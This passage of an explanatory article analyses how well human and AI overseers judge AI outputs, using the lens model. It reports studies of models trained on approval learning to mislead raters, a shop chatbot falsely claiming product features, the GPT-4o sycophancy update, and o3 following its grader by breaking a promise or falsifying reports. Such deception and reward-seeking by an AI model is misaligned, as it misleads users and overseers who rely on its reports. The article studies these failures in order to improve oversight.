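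Missing text explains only part of the original effect. When Chandna and colleagues went back to cutting the text but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing but did not fall as the reward rose. The newer model or the added reasoning must therefore have removed part of the effect. The researchers did not test these two changes separately, partly because each run took about three days on eight powerful processors.

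Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was part of the design. They argued that people checking long documents under time pressure cannot verify every answer, and that human judges in earlier research had not seen the full story either. They also said that cutting long texts is common in widely used training software, although the largest laboratories may be able to avoid it. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions neither choice, and that the judges in the earlier research had other help in deciding whether an argument was right. The reply is a reasonable defence of studying weak supervision, but it is less convincing as a defence of calling the training standard, because a developer who noticed that most questions were unanswerable would normally fix that first.

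The programming result is harder to dismiss because its reward came from running tests, not from a judge who lacked the story. But the experiment's code cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that reviewers found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not fix or rerun this experiment.

The critique did not include a repeat of the human study. The original raters did approve more wrong outputs after training, and the critique doesn't change those verdicts. It does change their likely cause, and therefore how far the finding applies to ordinary RLHF. The repaired experiment also leaves open whether the remaining wrong answers were more persuasive. Suppose they were, and the false positive rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2% as before. People would still accept fewer wrong answers in total, about 20 per 100 questions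 instead of 24, because accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they question how often standard training on paid raters' judgments produces that result. The original experiment cannot establish how often it does.

### Shop assistants that claim too much

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured a cue's loss of validity more directly, in a simulated shop where the cue was a chatbot's claim about a product. Another language model played a customer who wanted a particular feature, such as an 8K television screen, and who could see the prices but had to ask the chatbot about the features. The simulated customer rated the service straight after the conversation, and the researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings.

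In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), the same group compared the chatbot's claims with the information it had been given. The table shows how often the chatbot claimed that the cheapest product had the requested feature.

| The chatbot's information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

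Each situation came up equally often, so a chatbot that praised every product would have had support for 33% of its positive claims. Before training, the chatbot's information supported about 73% of its positive claims. After training, it supported 39%, only slightly above this baseline. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, fell from .575 to .269. When the researchers questioned the model separately, its estimates of whether a product had the feature had worsened less, so the training had mainly changed what it told customers.

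In a later test, 200 human participants shopped with one of two chatbots. The first was trained on immediate ratings, and the second on ratings that the simulated customer gave after learning how the purchase turned out. Immediately after the conversation, participants rated the two almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once they learned whether their purchases met the requirements, they rated the first chatbot 2.65 and the second 3.71. Participants regretted 64% of their purchases with the first chatbot and 23% with the second.

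Participants' first ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with how well the participants had actually done (p = .47), while their first ratings of the other chatbot did. A non-significant result does not prove that the correlation was zero, and the study used only ten shopping scenarios. The human test also did not include an untrained chatbot, so it cannot show how much training had reduced people's accuracy. Still, the study shows real customers giving similar ratings to good and bad service because they could not yet see the difference.

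The overseer who scored substance and polish could see the substance but gave it too little weight, which lowered G. A customer who cannot inspect the television, by contrast, has little to go on except the chatbot's claim, so R_e falls when that claim loses its validity. Training on approval can thus turn a task with good cues into one with weak cues, where even the best use of the evidence would leave many errors.

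### The GPT-4o update that users liked

A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on April 25, changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

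The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company says user feedback is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but can favour agreeable answers.

The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of judgment. In a trial, a small number of users seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI followed the users' judgment and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

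This is evidence from a real product that approval can rise while a quality the developer cares about gets worse. It is weaker evidence about RLHF in general, because OpenAI released several changes together, called its explanation an early assessment, and did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs ratings. Many of the conversations also have no answer key, so we cannot calculate how accurate users' ratings were. The expert testers may have noticed a valid cue that users in the trial missed, or they may have judged by a different criterion, since OpenAI had asked them whether the model behaved as intended and not only whether they enjoyed talking to it.

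### Models that follow their grader

In all these cases, training could have produced misleading outputs just because persuasive answers earned more reward, without the model representing its judge in any way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs.

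One experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 from four points in a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Two copies of each version were trained on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, for example, the grader rewarded double quotation marks in code while users preferred single ones, and in the other's the preferences were reversed. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If each copy adopts the style that its documents attribute to the grader, the model is sensitive to the grader's preferences. Because the documents give users the opposite preference, the model can't have chosen that style by assuming users wanted it too.

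On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets but smaller and uncertain on the other two. Behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership.

Another test of honesty gave the model a programming task it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor not to use a certain tool. When the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, the latest version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time. When the documents reversed those preferences, it broke its promise 9% of the time. For the earliest version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Results were similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

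These results don't show that o3 had learned to exploit people's habits, because no human judges took part and the grader's preferences came from fictional documents. They are still relevant to what might happen when those habits change. The reward model in the example of substance and polish is a fixed copy of one overseer's weights, and correcting the weights would correct the reward. But a model that adjusts to whatever it learns about its grader might also adjust to the correction. If the model learned that a company had told its raters to look for sources, it might cite more sources, even ones that didn't support its claims.

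## Which remedy fits which error

Telling raters to look for sources changes how they weigh cues, which helps only if matching (G) is low. If predictability (R_e) is low, raters need better evidence, and if consistency (R_s) is low, they need to judge the same cues more consistently. Few trials of these remedies computed the lens equation, so we usually have to infer from how a remedy works which term it raised.

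### Creating cues when R_e is low

Hartwig and Bond concluded that making liars and truth-tellers behave more differently would improve lie detection more than teaching people about the existing signs. An interviewer can do this by holding back evidence. Suppose a wallet has disappeared from a briefcase, and the police have found a suspect's fingerprints on the briefcase. If the interviewer mentions the fingerprints at the start, a guilty suspect can invent an innocent reason for touching it. If the interviewer asks for a full account first, the guilty suspect may deny having been near the briefcase, which contradicts the fingerprints. An innocent suspect has no reason to deny it, so holding back the evidence can produce a strong cue to lying.

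In a 2006 experiment by Hartwig and colleagues, 82 Swedish police trainees each interviewed one student, who was either guilty or innocent of a mock theft. Trainees who had learned to hold back evidence correctly judged 85% of the students they interviewed, compared with 56% for the other trainees. The method needs a fact that the suspect doesn't know the interviewer has. An overseer could similarly ask an AI agent to describe its work before mentioning which log entries they have read, although a method that works on human suspects may not work on an agent.

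Questioning an AI can produce valid cues, but people often fail to get them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants could question an early GPT model before answering. For each person, the model's initial answer was wrong on one question. In 72 of those 192 cases, the person still reached the right answer, and in 40 of the 72 they had drawn out a contradiction or pieced the answer together from several replies. But across all questions, participants were right only 71% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by accepting every initial answer.

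For most AI outputs, an overseer can ask for evidence that is easier to check than the output itself. Each kind leaves something out.

| Evidence | What it makes visible | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| An account given before the overseer reveals what they know | Contradictions with known facts | Falsehoods that fit the known facts |
| Tests | Wrong results on the tested inputs | Failures on all other inputs |
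| Links to sources | Whether a source exists and supports the claim | Errors in the source, and sources that disagree |
| A machine-checked proof | Whether the theorem follows from its assumptions | Whether the theorem says what the user wanted |

A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. The overseer no longer has to judge the reasoning, but still has to read the theorem. Suppose an AI proves that its sorting program always returns a list in ascending order. A program that always returned an empty list would satisfy that theorem. The theorem also needs a condition that the output contains the same items as the input, and the checker will not detect that this condition is missing.

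More evidence can also strengthen a mistaken belief. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people researched a model's long answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. People who search mainly for supporting evidence are likely to find some.

### Teaching better weights when G is low

A reviewer who trusts tidy comments needs to learn that such comments are just as common in wrong programs as in correct ones. Psychologists call this information cognitive feedback. Outcome feedback tells people only whether each verdict was right. It is hard to learn from when cues are fallible, because good and bad rules alike are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Outcome feedback did not help Jakesch and colleagues' participants recognise AI-written profiles.

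In 1989 Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor reviewed the experiments on cognitive feedback and distinguished three kinds. Task information describes how the cues relate to the truth, cognitive information describes how the person weighs them, and functional validity information describes how well the person's judgments fit the task. They concluded that task information was what improved performance. A company that shows reviewers how they weigh the cues should therefore expect little improvement unless it also shows them which cues predict errors. To do that, it has to check enough outputs to know which were wrong.

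Lie-detection training has a small effect, as we would expect if people already use roughly the right cues. In a 2016 meta-analysis of 30 studies, Hauch and colleagues found that training raised accuracy by an average of 0.33 standard deviations. Trained people recognised more lies (0.42) but hardly any more truths (0.06). If they had only become more suspicious, they would have misjudged more truths, so they probably also became better at telling lies from truths. Training on what people say worked better than training on body language or tone of voice.

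Training should help more with AI-made faces like those in Miller and colleagues' study, where people misread strong cues. In a 2025 study, Gray and colleagues gave some participants about five minutes of instruction on the faults in faces made by StyleGAN3, such as odd teeth and hair. People of ordinary ability recognised 51% of the AI faces with this training and 31% without it. Among people exceptionally good at recognising faces, the figures were 64% and 41%.

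The gain probably would not carry over to a different generator, since Guo and colleagues' annotators found no odd teeth in GPT-5's faces. Someone trained to check teeth might even trust those faces more. A training course should therefore end with a test on outputs from a model that supplied none of the course's examples.

### Steadying verdicts when R_s is low

When several people rate the same output, their random errors partly cancel. Suppose k raters each have an achievement of r₁, and any two raters' ratings correlate at ρ. If every rater's scores have a standard deviation of 1, the average of their scores has the same covariance with the truth as one rater's scores. But its variance is only [1 + (k − 1)ρ] ÷ k. Dividing the covariance by the new standard deviation gives the achievement of the average:

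r_k = r₁ × √(k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ])

Wen and colleagues' programming reviewers had an achievement of .49, and their verdicts correlated with one another at .63. The average verdict of three such reviewers would reach about .56. Even an unlimited number would reach only .62, because averaging cannot remove errors that reviewers share. Averaging helps more when raters disagree more. The clinicians' ratings of accuracy had a reliability of .09. At that correlation, the average rating of five equally accurate raters would have almost twice the achievement of one rater.

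Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found shared errors in a fact-checking task. They recruited people online to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. Single ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes 80.6%. If five raters were each right 75% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right about 90% of the time, so some sentences were evidently hard for almost everyone.

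Discussion may add little to voting. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people read a debate between two AI models about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development and decided which of two statements was true. Those who then discussed it in small groups were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards. Combining people's separate verdicts in a vote weighted by confidence gave the right answer 65.3% of the time, compared with about 61% for individuals. Weighting by confidence made sense in this task because people who were at least 85% sure were right 75% of the time. It would have been a mistake with the faces in Miller and colleagues' study, where most people were more confident when they were wrong.

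Bootstrapping removes one person's noise without hiring anyone else, by replacing the person with a formula fitted to their own judgments. In an example the psychologist Robyn Dawes gave in 1979, graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades from ten pieces of information. Their predictions correlated with the actual grades at .33 on average. Formulas fitted to each student's predictions correlated with them at .50.

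The formula is steadier because it applies the same weights to every case, but it keeps any weights that are wrong. Dawes also reported that formulas with random weights scored .51 when the direction of each cue was right, and formulas that weighted all the cues equally scored .60. The students' own weights were therefore no better than random weights with the right directions. An oversight team with too little data to estimate weights could choose a few cues whose direction it has checked and weight them equally.

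If people read the cues in the wrong direction, removing noise from their judgments makes those judgments less accurate. For the faces in Miller and colleagues' study, the cue-based part of achievement was about −.36 and R_s was .80, so a formula fitted to the participants' verdicts would have an achievement of about −.45 (−.36 ÷ .80). Majority voting has the same drawback. If five people each matched the participants' accuracy of 42.6% and made independent errors, their majority would be right about 36% of the time.

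### AI critics, evidence and debate

AI help can affect any of the three terms, depending on what it shows the overseer. A critic, an AI that points out possible faults in an output, mainly supplies new cues. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested an early critic, OpenAI's CriticGPT, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, choosing bugs that an AI critic missed at least some of the time. CriticGPT caught substantially more of them than other contractors did, although those contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. It also found hundreds of errors in training data that human raters had marked "flawless".

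But CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. These false reports are misleading cues that overseers must be able to recognise. When contractors edited the critic's comments, they caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. They often deleted comments but less often added their own, so they mainly filtered what the AI had found.

Jain and colleagues compared ten ways of helping people check facts. Their AI checker searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences, more often than most human raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

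The researchers then gave people the AI's help on the sentences it was unsure about. When people saw its explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. With only search results and quotations, they benefited when the AI was right and were not misled when it was wrong, and the combined accuracy reached 91.3%. This difference makes sense in lens terms, because quotations are evidence about the sentence, while the AI's verdict was a weak cue on these sentences. But as raters gained practice, the quotations stopped helping and the more directive help made them less accurate. The answer key came from other human raters, so the study could not detect errors that those raters shared with the participants.

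Overseers can also read an argument for each possible answer. Half of Recchia and colleagues' participants read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. They did better than the other half when the model's initial answer was wrong, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly (73% and 69%), and neither group beat the model's 75%. Reading both arguments made people move less towards the model's answer, but the reduction was not clearly larger when the model was wrong than when it was right. So the arguments seem to have changed people's bias towards accepting the model's answers more than their ability to tell good answers from bad ones.

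In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and respond to each other. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this with claims about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Half of their 68 participants were sceptical of the scientific consensus. Participants judged each claim before and after either a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or a conversation with a single copy. The single copy argued for the wrong answer half the time.

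| | Before | After | Correlation of final verdicts with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% right | 70.1% right | .41 |
| Single adviser | 61.4% right | 60.0% right | .20 |

The last column is achievement, r_a. By the rough conversion used for the festival game, people's verdicts had an achievement of about .26 before a debate and .23 before talking to the single adviser. Compared with these starting values, debate raised achievement by about .15, and the single adviser made little difference on average. The single adviser still persuaded people often. When it argued against someone who had started with the right answer, the person kept that answer only 49.3% of the time. Debate's advantage over the single adviser was 15.2 percentage points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics, a difference that could be due to chance.

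Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern with newer debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a conversation with a single adviser. The debate group happened to start ten points lower, so the final gap of about nine points is a fairer measure of the benefit than the sixteen-point rise. Neither study coded the cues in the debates, so we can't tell which term of the equation rose. An opponent who points out a flaw gives the judge a new cue and may also persuade the judge to stop trusting a misleading one.

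An adviser that is wrong half the time is also easy to beat. An AI that a company uses is usually right, so the company needs to know whether people with help do better than the AI alone. Recchia and colleagues found that they did worse. Carro and colleagues' data suggest the same, since GPT-5.2 chose the right statement 84.9% of the time before reading any debate, far more often than people did after reading one. Debate may still be worthwhile when the overseer has reason to distrust the model, because the model's accuracy on questions with known answers doesn't show whether it is honest about the others.

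### Language models as judges

Accuracy like GPT-5.2's is a good argument for letting models judge, but a model can also weigh cues wrongly, and its errors would then affect every output it judged. Debate does not reliably correct such errors. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose to 90.4% after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall was not statistically significant.

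Laubrock applied the lens equation to open-weight models deciding whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The models had 4 to 12 billion parameters and were tested before and after post-training. One set of texts contained 300 chat messages, some written by students and the rest by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Laubrock measured 34 properties of each message, such as word length, sentence structure and readability. Together, these properties predicted moderately well whether a person or an AI had written a message, with an R_e of .56, or .40 on messages left out of the fitting.

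The study scored each model's judgment by how much more probable the model made the answer "AI" than the answer "human". This gives a graded score even for a model that almost always gives the same answer, as many did. Most of the post-trained models weighted the properties in the wrong direction. G was −.49 and −.58 for two sizes of Gemma 3, −.57 for Apertus and −.61 for Qwen3. The models treated long words and adjectives as signs of AI, although the students used more of both. Laubrock suggests that the models may have applied an outdated stereotype of AI writing as formal and elaborate, but the study could not test this.

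Post-training does not explain all of the error, because Qwen3 already had a G of −.53 before it. OLMo 2, by contrast, had a positive G of .37 after the first stage of post-training.

Researchers can look for cues inside a model, which they cannot do with a human judge. Laubrock trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict authorship from the numbers a model computes as it reads. The probes had a median d′ of 1.35 on messages they had not seen, while the post-trained models' own answers to the same question had a d′ between −0.81 and 0.28. In Funder's terms, the models had detected valid cues but did not use them correctly. The probes had a G of .69 to .78, as expected, because Laubrock fitted them to the true authorship. A classifier that only counted words did at least as well as the probes, so the cues were fairly ordinary features of the text.

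Laubrock also tried teaching better weights, the remedy for a low G. Adding about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a training set for OLMo 2 had very different effects on three kinds of text.

| Texts judged | d′ without the labelled news | d′ with the labelled news |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper articles | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 |

The improvement held when the AI texts used for testing came from different models than those used for training. It disappeared when the texts changed from news to chat, because some features that mark AI-written news are more common in human chat messages. Even with correct labels, the model learned a rule that worked for news but was backwards for chat, and the same could happen to people who learn from one kind of example.

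These results may not apply to the strongest current models. In a pilot, Claude Opus 4.6 still labeled few of the AI messages as AI, but its confidence ratings ranked the messages much better than chance (an AUC of .69 to .90, depending on the prompt). People in a separate experiment scored .82, so replacing them with one of the small models would have made detection worse. Other researchers cannot repeat the German analysis, because Laubrock could not share the texts. In a related test on public data, models judged whether statements containing "not" were true, and post-training corrected several models that had been misreading them. The effect of post-training therefore depends on the judgment, and a company would have to measure it for its own task.

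An AI judge's explanations may not reveal which cues it uses. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six older models choose between pairs of answers with invented labels. GPT-4o chose the first of two factual answers 30 percentage points more often when it was labelled "2025" and the other "1950" than when the labels were swapped, but never mentioned the date in its explanations. Qwen3 mentioned the date in 57% of its explanations, and its choices still shifted by 32 points.

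### Diagnosing a team's own errors

A team can run a simple lens analysis on its own records, whether its judges are people or models.

1. Draw a random sample of several hundred judged outputs, including both approved and rejected ones. If rejections are rare, sample more of them and reduce their weight in the analysis to match their real share.
2. Have someone establish the truth about each output without seeing the verdict. This person needs more time or better tools than the overseers had.
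3. Calculate d′ and c. If overseers can tell good outputs from bad ones but approve too many bad ones, change the threshold for approval before trying anything else.
4. Put about 50 of the outputs back in the queue, unmarked, and compare each overseer's two verdicts to measure noise.
5. Code five to ten cues, and record whether the overseer opened each log or source. Fit the two regressions for each overseer on part of the sample and check them on the rest.
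6. Calculate how much each remedy could gain. Ignoring C, perfect matching would give an achievement of R_e·R_s, and perfect consistency would give G·R_e.
7. Try the chosen remedy with some of the overseers while the others work as before. Repeat the analysis when the AI model changes.

Suppose a team finds an R_e of .40, an R_s of .70 and a G of .90, with C close to zero. Achievement is about .25. Perfect matching would raise it to .28 and perfect consistency to .36. Both together would raise it only to .40, so although averaging more raters would help somewhat, the team mainly needs better evidence. If R_e were .80 and G were .40 instead, achievement would be about .22. Perfect consistency would raise it only to .32, while perfect matching would raise it to .56, so the team should teach its overseers which cues to trust.

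If C is clearly above zero, the team has probably left a valid cue off its list. Before paying for new tools, it can look for a feature shared by the outputs that the overseers judged more accurately than the formula did, and add that feature to the list.
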